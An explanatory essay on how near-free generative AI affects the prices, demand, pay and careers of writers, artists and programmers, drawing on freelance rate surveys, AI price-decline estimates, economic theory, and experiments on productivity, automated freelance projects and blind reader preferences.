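# The economics of creative and intellectual work that AI makes nearly free

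## What has become cheap, and the terms needed to judge the effects

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or program code in response to a written instruction. It became a mass product after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its models now draft articles, draw illustrations and write working programs for a small fraction of what a person charges. Economists study how this affects people who write, draw and code for a living, the prices of their work, the attention of audiences, and copyright. These effects depend largely on which costs have fallen and by how much.

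The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026) lists median rates of 25 to 45 cents a word for articles written for hire. At those rates, a 1,000-word article of the kind a company orders for its website costs $250 to $450. The rates come from a survey in which more than 1,100 members reported what they charged during 2025.

Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a fragment of text. The investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so the article comes to about 1,330 tokens. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on public sale, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, writing the article costs a little over five cents, and reading a 500-word brief adds half a cent. Franzen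 (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives a price of 50 cents per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a model for routine work at the cheap end of the market, so one cent buys the output for about fifteen articles.

These figures slightly overstate AI's price advantage. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers bill for it as output. If the reasoning were ten times as long as the article, the Fable bill would be about 59 cents. Members of a professional association probably also charge more than the average freelancer on an online marketplace, and the two articles may not be equally good. Even so, $250 is more than four hundred times 59 cents, and that ratio is at the low end of the range.

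Economists call the cost of making a work once, before anyone sells a copy, its first-copy cost. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, which for a printer is one more copy. An article that costs $350 to write costs 35 cents per reader if a thousand people read it and about a third of a cent if a hundred thousand do, so publishers and record companies with large audiences have long had an advantage. Digital copying brought the cost of a further copy close to zero decades ago, but it did not reduce the $350 cost of writing the article.

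Generative AI reduces the $350 cost of writing the article. For someone running a model, marginal cost means the cost of producing one more new text, image or program, and that has dropped from hundreds of dollars to cents. If each reader brings in one cent of advertising revenue, the freelancer's article needs 35,000 readers to pay for itself, and the Fable draft needs six.

### How fast the cost is falling

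The best-known estimate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) in mathematics, hard science and games of skill over three years. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. By their comparison, that is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries.

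Roodman and Bye's leading example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. In January 2025, scoring 75% with OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. This drop is steeper than average because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

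Another method gives a far smaller number. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices for text and code models to a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and estimated the market price of a given level of capability each month. Between January 2025 and July 2026 that price fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range from roughly 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, while the average list price rose.

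The estimates conflict largely because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who needs a fixed standard of work and switches to a cheaper model as soon as one meets it. Zhu follows the whole price list, including expensive models. The Epoch figure is the closer guide for someone who wants routine product descriptions, but it is badly misleading for a firm that always buys the newest model. Zhu also warns that benchmark questions may leak into training data, which could affect both estimates, because a cheap model trained on the questions will look as good as an expensive one. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks, the estimated fall in price shrank sharply under two of three statistical treatments.

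Zhu then tried to calculate the cost of a completed task, since a model with cheap tokens may use more of them. The data did not establish that this cost had fallen, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's frontier, so Zhu could not use them to test Epoch's result.

Nils Lehr, in a comment under Roodman and Bye's post, points out that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. This affects how long prices stay low, but it matters less to a client choosing today between a freelancer and a model, who pays the current price whether or not it covers the developer's costs.

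The dispute hardly matters for the 1,000-word article, because no client will notice whether the draft costs five cents or a fifteenth of a cent. It can matter for large pieces of software. A program that takes a model ten million output tokens to write costs $400 at Fable's price and $5 at Luna's, so a client might well care whether the cheaper model can do the job. Pictures are harder to discuss precisely. The EFA's members reported a median of $350 for a book cover, but neither Epoch's five benchmarks nor Zhu's price index covers image generation.

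### What still costs money

Besides drafting an article, somebody has to decide that it is worth having and what it should argue, check its claims, bring it up to the client's standard, and get people to read it. The freelancer's $250 to $450 pays for some of this work, since a competent writer chooses an angle and checks facts while drafting, but the five cents for an AI draft pays for none of it.

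The EFA's chart lists prices for some of the remaining work. Copyediting a business text costs 3 to 4 cents a word, or $30 to $40 for the article, which is at least 500 times the cost of the Fable draft. Help with marketing costs $50 to $60 an hour. If the client pays for copyediting and two hours of marketing help in either case, the total is $380 to $610 with a human writer and $130 to $160 with a model. Using the model cuts the total by about two-thirds to three-quarters, a much smaller drop than the several-thousandfold fall in the cost of the draft. The saving shrinks further if the client also has to pay someone to check the model's facts.

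Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's post, makes the same point about AI work in general. Mira argues that the price of getting an answer has collapsed, while "the price of trust", meaning retries, checks and human sign-off, should fall much more slowly. The prediction is a guess, but a plausible one. AI can do some of the checking and may well take over more, but whoever is responsible for the result still has to decide when to believe it.

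Promotion is the exception because it competes for readers' time, which cheaper drafts do not increase. If every client has more articles to promote, each may need to spend more to be noticed.

### The earlier shock

Cheap technology has disrupted these markets once before, and economists have studied that episode closely. Before digitization, a handful of New York publishers dominated book sales, and an author they all rejected had few ways to reach the public. In November 2007 Amazon opened its Kindle store for electronic books and a service that let authors publish there without an editor's approval.

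*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) summarizes earlier findings on digitization. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015) found that digital distribution and self-publishing led to many more titles and let in new authors, and that many books that were first self-published became best sellers. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) found that digitization also widened the choice of songs and may have raised the quality of what listeners ended up with.

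Rejected work can include good work because people are bad at predicting what will succeed. Suppose a record company receives 1,000 songs and can afford to release 100. If its staff could judge perfectly, the 900 rejects would all be worse than the worst song released, and listeners would lose little by never hearing them. But suppose the staff judge poorly, and one reject in a hundred would have been a hit. Once releasing a song costs next to nothing, all 900 come out, and listeners gain nine hits they would otherwise never have heard. The other 891 do little harm as long as people can ignore them.

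The precedent is encouraging for audiences, but it applies only partly to generative AI. Digitization made it cheap to copy and distribute a book, but somebody still had to spend months writing it. Even the rejected manuscripts had therefore passed a filter of sorts, because few people spend a year on a novel they have no faith in. Generative AI weakens that filter. As Reimers and Waldfogel note, it may also change the quality of new works, by lending skill to people who lack it and by helping good writers write more. Whether the best works get better therefore depends on the quality of the new works as well as their number.

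### Terms for measuring the effects

One example illustrates most of the remaining terms. An online shop buys 100 product descriptions a year from a freelance copywriter at $50 each, and each takes an hour to write. The copywriter starts using AI, works 10% faster and cuts the price by 10%, to $45.

The effect on the shop's spending and the copywriter's hours depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the shop now orders 120 descriptions, the elasticity is 2. It spends $5,400 where it used to spend $5,000, and the copywriter works 108 hours. If it orders only 105, the elasticity is 0.5, its spending drops to $4,725 and the copywriter's hours for the year fall to 94.5. Spending and hours rise when the elasticity is above about 1 and fall when it is below. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research on AI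 and employment by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), makes the general point that technology can add jobs if buyers respond to lower prices by buying much more. But an elasticity measured on a 10% price cut is a weak guide to the effect of a 99.9% cut, because a shop with 400 products has no use for 40,000 descriptions.

In this story the copywriter uses the AI, but the shop could also use it directly and stop ordering descriptions. A substitute replaces something and lowers demand for it, while a complement is used with something and raises demand for it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give as examples the self-checkout machine, which replaces cashiers, and the autopilot, which makes a pilot's work more valuable. The same model can be a substitute for the copywriter and a complement to the editor who now has ten times as many descriptions to correct.

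Researchers often cannot observe which of these is happening, so they estimate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a copywriter's job has ten tasks and a model could help with six, the exposure is 60%. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones, and that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. Exposure measures what is technically feasible, not whether employers will adopt the tool, how soon, or whether workers will gain or lose when they do.

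Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. If a good description of the shop's best-selling lamp is worth $80 to the shop and costs $50, the surplus is $30. If the price falls to five cents, the surplus is $79.95. The shop may then also order a description of a doorstop that hardly sells, which is worth $2 to it and which it would never have bought at $50. That adds $1.95. Most of the gain in this example is the $49.95 the shop saves on the lamp description, which is money the copywriter used to earn. Consumer surplus counts the buyer's gain but not the copywriter's loss, so it can rise a lot even when the people who did the work lose their livelihoods.

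To attribute any such loss to AI, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose monthly copywriting jobs on a freelance site fall from 1,000 to 700 in the year after ChatGPT's release, while jobs for event photographers fall from 1,000 to 900 because clients everywhere are cutting budgets. The method attributes 200 of the 300 lost copywriting jobs to AI.

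That answer assumes that copywriting would have lost the same 100 jobs without AI. It would also be wrong if AI affected the comparison group. Clients who save money on copy might spend it on photographers, for example, and the estimate would then overstate the damage. In some markets, AI has affected every group. Reimers and Waldfogel, who study Amazon's electronic books, compare categories where the number of new titles grew quickly with categories where it grew slowly, presuming that AI contributed more to the fast growth. This comparison misses any effect AI had on both groups alike.

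## What economic theory predicts for prices, entry and pay

AI can help a copywriter do the whole job faster, but often it takes over only some parts of a job, a case economists analyse with the task model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and work out what happens to workers when a task moves from one to the other.

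Suppose a client pays $200 for an article, and the writer has five tasks that take equal time: choosing an angle, gathering material, drafting, checking facts, and fitting the text to the client's house style. Each task earns the writer $40. If a model does the drafting for a few cents, the writer loses $40 an article, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But the article now costs about $160, so the client may order more. If orders rise from 1,000 to 1,250, writers earn $200,000 as before, because each extra article still needs a person for four tasks. This is the productivity effect. AI may also create new work for people, such as finding invented facts in AI drafts. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement, because it brings people back into production.

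Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always reduces labour's share of the value an industry produces, and may reduce total demand for labour even as productivity rises. New tasks for workers always raise both, but there is no guarantee that enough will appear to offset automation. They attribute three decades of slow employment growth to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

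Some new tasks have already appeared in creative and technical work. Clients of the freelance marketplace Upwork now hire people to connect AI models to their applications and to improve AI output. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, find that fixed-price budgets for AI-related jobs are about 52% higher than for other jobs in the same line of work and month. This is consistent with reinstatement, though the researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the finding, and posted budgets may differ from what freelancers earn.

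Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, wages can rise when technology handles the less expert parts of a job and demand for the specialist grows, but they can fall when technology gives an expert's skill to more people, even if more people then find work in the occupation. For example, software that corrects spelling gives an editor more time for harder problems, while software that writes competent prose lets people who could never have sold an article compete with those who could. Routine commercial writing seems closer to the second case, since competent prose was much of what the client paid for.

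### How much more buyers want

The productivity effect depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity stays constant, cutting the price to a quarter multiplies the quantity bought by four raised to the power of the elasticity. For example, the price might fall to $50 in a market where buyers had been paying $200 each for 1,000 articles, or $200,000 in all.

| Elasticity | Articles bought | Total spending | Pay to people if they receive half | Pay to people if they receive a fifth |
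|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.0 | 4,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.5 | 8,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| 2.5 | 32,000 | $1,600,000 | $800,000 | $320,000 |

If the price of an article falls to a quarter and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, buyers take eight times as many articles and spend twice as much. But if workers receive only a fifth of that spending, their income falls from $200,000 to $80,000. At $50 an hour, their total work falls from 4,000 hours to 1,600, as the time they spend on each article drops from four hours to 12 minutes. To keep their income the same, spending would have to grow fivefold, which would take an elasticity of about 2.2.

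The results depend heavily on the assumption that people receive a fifth of the price. When the client pays $50 and the person receives $10, somebody else keeps $40, although running the model costs a few cents. Competition among software companies and agencies should reduce that margin. If the price fell to $10 and all of it went to people, buyers would order nearly 90,000 articles at an elasticity of 1.5, and people would earn almost $900,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would earn about $45,000.

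It is hard to believe in the 90,000 articles. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives a reason for doubt and supports it with two centuries of industrial history.

Bessen starts by calculating how productivity affects employment. If a worker's output per hour rises by 1%, each unit needs 1% less labour, and in a competitive market its price also falls by 1%. The quantity buyers demand then rises by a percentage equal to the price elasticity of demand. The percentage change in hours worked is therefore that elasticity minus one, so at an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% gain in productivity raises employment by 0.5%.

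Demand becomes less elastic as goods get cheaper. Bessen's very rough estimates for the United States put the elasticity for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. When cloth was expensive, many people had uses for it that they could not afford, so they bought much more as the price fell. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales little. American makers of broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for part of that drop.

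Total spending on articles can also rise and then fall as the price drops. Suppose clients have 3,000 possible uses for an article, with values spread evenly between nothing and $300. At $200 they buy 1,000 articles and spend $200,000. At $150 they buy 1,500 and spend $225,000, the most they would spend at any price. At $50 they buy 2,500 and spend $125,000, and at $10 they buy 2,900 and spend $29,000. A researcher who studied a small price cut from $200 would measure an elasticity of 2 and might forecast a boom in spending, but spending would fall once the price went below $150. Buyers would gain from each price cut, with their consumer surplus rising from $50,000 at $200 to $312,500 at $50.

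Cotton took most of two centuries to go through this growth and decline. The cost of a draft article has fallen several thousandfold in about four years, so a market for routine text could pass through its growth phase before anyone could train for it. New uses might delay the decline. A shop that never wanted 40,000 product descriptions might want a different one for each customer, adding to the 3,000 uses in the example.

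Bessen's calculation also assumes that every unit still needs some human labour, and that buyers have no close substitute whose price is falling quickly. Neither assumption may hold for creative and intellectual work. An AI draft is a very close substitute for a human-written article, so demand for articles written by people can collapse even if total demand for articles rises sharply.

### When nobody knows which works will succeed

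Books, songs and pictures differ from cloth because the success of each new one is uncertain. Reimers and Waldfogel build their model of book publishing on this uncertainty. In the model, a would-be author writes a book if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so more people write when AI lowers the cost. As after digitization, more attempts should produce more successes, though AI can also change how good a typical attempt is. They therefore separate the number of new books from the distribution of their quality, where quality means whatever makes people want to buy a book.

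Suppose that new books triple from 1,000 to 3,000, that quality follows a bell curve, and that average quality falls by 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely quality varies. About two-thirds of books lie within one of the average.)

The average book is worse, and so is the book at any given percentile. The best book is about as good as before, because tripling the number of books almost exactly offsets the lower average. The 100th-best book is better by about a quarter of a standard deviation, because it is now at the edge of the top thirtieth instead of the top tenth. About 170 books are now at least as good as the old 100th-best. Average quality would have to fall by 0.55 standard deviations to cancel the gain at that rank.

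More entry thus improves the hundredth-best book more than the best one. Reimers and Waldfogel's illustration has the same feature. They compare 200,000 books with a million whose average quality is half a standard deviation lower, and describe the larger set as better at each rank. By an exact calculation, the larger set is better only from about the 750th-best book down, and slightly worse at the ranks above that.

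Readers gain less than the number of books suggests. In the simplest version of the demand model that Reimers and Waldfogel use, each reader's consumer surplus is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is a book's quality and the sum runs over all the books on sale. Because of the logarithm, equal additions to the sum add less and less surplus. In the example, the sum rises 2.2-fold, but consumer surplus rises by only 11% if an average book in the original market is as attractive as buying nothing. If books are less attractive than that, the percentage gain is larger. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the actual gain from AI books as modest in the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*.

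The model's predictions are less favorable for authors. Suppose readers spend $6 million a year on new books in some genre, and writing one takes $6,000 worth of an author's time. If all authors have the same chances, people keep entering until there are 1,000 books, each earning $6,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000 and readers spend no more than before, entry continues until there are 3,000 books earning $2,000 each on average. This fall in average revenue per work, which happens when works multiply faster than spending and attention, is called dilution. An author who writes without AI still needs to earn $6,000 per book to break even, which is now three times the average. Many will continue anyway because they like writing, even though they will earn less than their time is worth.

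### Stars and the middle

Average pay hides how unequal earnings from creative work are. Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons for this inequality in his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. Audiences do not consider a mediocre performance a good substitute for an excellent one, even at a lower price. And a recording or broadcast lets one performer serve any number of people at little extra cost.

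Suppose ten towns each have a singer who performs to 1,000 people at $10 a ticket, so each singer earns $10,000. One singer is slightly better than the rest, but this makes little difference because nobody travels to another town for a slightly better song. Once recordings are sold at $10 each, all 10,000 people can choose among the ten singers. If most agree on who is best, that singer earns close to $100,000 and the others earn very little, even though the difference in talent is the same as before.

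Adler (2005) argues in *Stardom and Talent* that a star may be no more talented than their rivals. In Adler's view, part of the pleasure of music or books comes from knowing them well and talking about them with others, so people gain by following artists whom others already follow. This explanation may matter more as works multiply, because nobody can sample 3,000 books to find the best, and readers may instead choose an author they have heard of.

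Neither account proves that cheap AI works will make stars richer. In Reimers and Waldfogel's model, readers' tastes differ, and each new book takes a few readers from all the others. In the example with 3,000 books, the best book's share of sales falls from about 1.5% to 0.7%. Whether stars gain depends on how much audiences agree about what they like and how they find what they read.

The prediction is clearer for people in the middle, who may have to cut their prices sharply even if their work is still better than AI's. Suppose clients would pay up to $20 for a rough text, $60 for a competent one and $300 for an outstanding one. If AI then supplies, for almost nothing, a text they value at $55, nobody will pay a writer for a rough one. The competent writer can charge at most $5, the difference in value between the competent text and AI's, which is 92% less than before. The outstanding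 writer can still charge up to $245, which is 18% less.

The mathematical model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) produces the same pattern. AI takes over the low end of the market, human creators move to an expensive niche, and the middle tier disappears. In the simulations, incomes also collapse temporarily because AI spreads faster than people can learn new skills. These results come from a model with assumed behaviour, so they show what could happen rather than what has happened. They also depend on the best people remaining better than AI. If the free text in the example came to be worth $290, the outstanding writer could charge only $10.

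### Complements: live performance, reputation and trust

When a good becomes cheap, the things people use with it often gain value. Recorded music is the usual precedent. The average price of an American concert ticket rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17%. Krueger (2005), in *The Economics of Real Superstars*, considered several explanations and tentatively favoured the idea that bands had kept tickets cheap because concerts sold albums, and had less reason to do so after file sharing and CD copying cut into album sales.

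The precedent of musicians earning money from tours is of limited help to most people whose work AI now produces. Copywriters, for example, have nothing to perform, and concerts pay well mainly for musicians who already have an audience.

Reputation and trust matter more widely. A publisher can read all of ten manuscripts, but with a thousand, some of them fluent and wrong, it will rely more on the author's record. That raises the value of an established byline, and of editors and reviewers whose judgement others trust. It also hurts newcomers, who used to build a reputation on the routine jobs that AI now does.

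In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, extends the argument to the whole economy. Imas predicts that as automated goods get cheaper, spending will move to a "relational sector", where the human who provides a thing is part of its value. Imas compares this to the movement of 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. The idea is plausible for portraits, concerts and novels by admired authors, but much less so for a shop's description of a lamp, since customers do not care who wrote it. Freelancers sell companies a lot of this kind of work, and a company will rarely pay extra for human authorship unless its own customers notice.

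### Growth or decline

The strongest argument that AI could increase creative employment is that lower prices would bring in new customers. A village bakery that could not afford a $500 illustration, or a small charity that could not afford $50,000 for its own software, might become a customer. Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Bessen adds that automation has usually been partial. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. If AI also leaves some steps to people, and demand grows enough, those steps could employ more people than the whole job once did.

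Fortune (2026) raises the objection, in an article on the paradox, that perhaps most of the demand was already being met and AI just does the same work with fewer people. Cash machines did not increase bank teller employment in the long run, and accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew.

The case for decline is strongest where AI does the entire job. Bessen concedes that demand no longer matters then, because buyers can satisfy all of it without hiring anyone. In 2019 Bessen expected full automation to remain rare for ten or twenty years, since AI still failed at much of what people did. That forecast is less reassuring now that a client can get a usable product description or stock illustration from one instruction. Software looks more promising for workers, because programs have to work with other systems and be maintained, and because many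 organisations want programs they have never been able to afford.

Three measurements would settle the argument in any particular market. The first is total spending on both people and AI tools. If it grows as prices fall, the elasticity of demand is above 1. The number of articles or images cannot show this, since it rises whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 1.5. The second is the share of spending that goes to people. Their total income grows only if spending rises by a larger factor than their share falls. The third is their income per person and per hour worked, which shows whether the market is supporting more careers or just more part-time attempts.

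For books and music, the useful measures are the number of works that find a real audience and the share of revenue that goes to the top 1% of creators. For complementary work such as editing and reviewing, they are the rates people charge and whether newcomers can still find the first jobs that build a reputation.

According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, most models compare the economy before a shock with the economy after everyone has adjusted, leaving out the unemployment and slow retraining that displaced workers go through in between. A study in the first two years could therefore record losses that later disappear. It could also record a boom that later ends, as in the market for cotton cloth, where employment grew for decades before it fell.

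## Controlled experiments on cost savings and on what buyers value

Theory doesn't settle how much labour AI saves on a piece of work or how much more buyers will pay if a person made it, but experiments can measure both. Researchers randomly assign people to get the AI tool or not, or to see the work labelled as human-made or AI-made, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the tool or the label.

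### Time saved by writers and programmers

The best-known early trial is *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, grant writers and consultants, two short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT on the second. Those participants took about 40% less time than the others, and graders from the same occupations scored their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most, as one would expect if AI gives more people an expert's skill.

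The tasks required no knowledge of a particular client, and nobody had to answer for mistakes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find this typical, since more than 70% of the experiments they review use simple, well-defined tasks. Time savings and other productivity gains range from 20% to 60% in controlled trials and from 15% to 30% in field experiments at workplaces. They also warn of "passive pasting", where participants hand in the model's text unchanged. If many participants do this, the trial measures the model's speed more than the writer's, and a client could get the same text without the writer.

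Results for software vary even more with the task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server from scratch. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 56% less time than those without it. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sells the tool.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may use and change), who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. They had detailed knowledge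 of their projects that the AI lacked, which may explain part of the difference between this trial and the web server trial.

METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

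An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on nine of them and 90% on the tenth. The average saving is 13.5%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment for fear of having to do it by hand, the measured saving is 5%.

TFD's (2026) reanalysis of the later data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits this explanation. TFD estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. METR believes the true saving was larger in early 2026 than in early 2025, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

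Surveys are a poor substitute for experiments. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in 2025. Records of developers' output outside experiments avoid both problems, but the tools are not randomly assigned in those settings.

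### Whole projects done by AI agents

These trials measure how much faster a person works with AI, but a client may care more about whether the model can do the job alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them supplied by freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including 3D models, architectural plans, video, sound, logos and data analysis. They took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, and the median price was $200.

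The researchers gave each client's brief and files to AI agents, which are models that can operate software and carry out many steps on their own. Three evaluators compared each result with the professional's work. An agent passed if most of them thought that its work met the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

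In October 2025, work by the best agent, Manus, passed evaluation on 2.5% of projects, which would have earned it $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work and missing parts in 36%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly creative jobs, such as sound effects for a retro video game, logos and advertising images, along with written reports and interactive charts.

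The rate has since risen from about 4% in February 2026 to 15.8% by the middle of the year, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the index. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, and 17.9% for its immediate predecessor.

A client can use these rates to decide how much an AI attempt is worth. If the client tries the agent first and hires a freelancer only when it fails, each success saves the freelancer's price. The attempt is therefore worth at most that price multiplied by the success rate.

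| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate | Value of an attempt at a $200 project (the median) | Value of an attempt at a $633 project (the average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | $8 | $26 |
| Mid-2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

Using an agent on these projects costs far more than the five cents it takes to draft an article. The Center for AI Safety capped spending per project at $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models it tested. Most attempts stayed under the cap, but an attempt at the median project that came near $150 would have cost almost five times what it was worth. At 41.3%, many more attempts are worth what they cost.

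Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, autoflation, which is the fall in the total cost of the 240 projects if the buyer always uses the cheapest method that works. It counts failed attempts as free, so it gives a higher estimate of savings than the table does.

The table is also generous in assuming that the client can recognise a failure at no cost. The evaluators needed 11 minutes on average, and they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a real client does not have. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. Checking is therefore still a real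 expense, and AI cannot yet be trusted to do it alone.

Mazeika and colleagues also left some important kinds of work out of the index, including projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that these exclusions tilt the index towards multimedia, where AI is weak. They compare it with OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks come from 44 occupations and mostly involve research and writing. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, while GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval tasks.

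Both tests give the AI complete instructions at the start, whereas real clients often work out what they want by reacting to drafts. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to move people towards delegating and checking work, and do not take them as a sign that whole jobs will disappear. That seems right for employees with many duties, but it is less reassuring for a freelancer who sells logos one at a time, because projects like those in the index are their whole job.

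### Blind comparisons with professionals

A client buying a logo cares mainly about whether it works. Readers and art buyers may also care who made a thing, so researchers have tested separately how much they like a work when they don't know who made it.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. The writers and three AI models imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which.

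When the models had only a prompt with sample passages, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. General readers chose the AI text as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The trained writers now preferred the AI excerpt for quality 58% of the time and for faithfulness to the author's style 74% of the time. General readers preferred it 70% and 80% of the time. Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing the clichés that had put off the trained writers. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

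Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which someone still has to edit into a book. Copyediting it at freelance rates for business prose would cost another $3,000 to $4,000, and making the plot coherent could cost much more.

This is strong evidence about short passages and weaker evidence about books. A reader can enjoy 450 words of a voice that would grow tiresome over 300 pages. The task also favoured the AI, because the human writers had to imitate someone else's style. Even so, ordinary readers' preferences do not seem to result only from this design. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI text. The study's models are now well behind the best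 ones.

The largest comparison of human and AI pictures is a quiz that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024, analysed in *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). More than 11,000 people looked at 24 well-regarded human works and 26 AI pictures and judged whether a human or AI had made each one. The median respondent got 60% right, and the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both AI-made. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, compared with 60% among its greatest admirers. The test favoured AI, though, because people who make AI art submitted the AI pictures and presumably sent their best.

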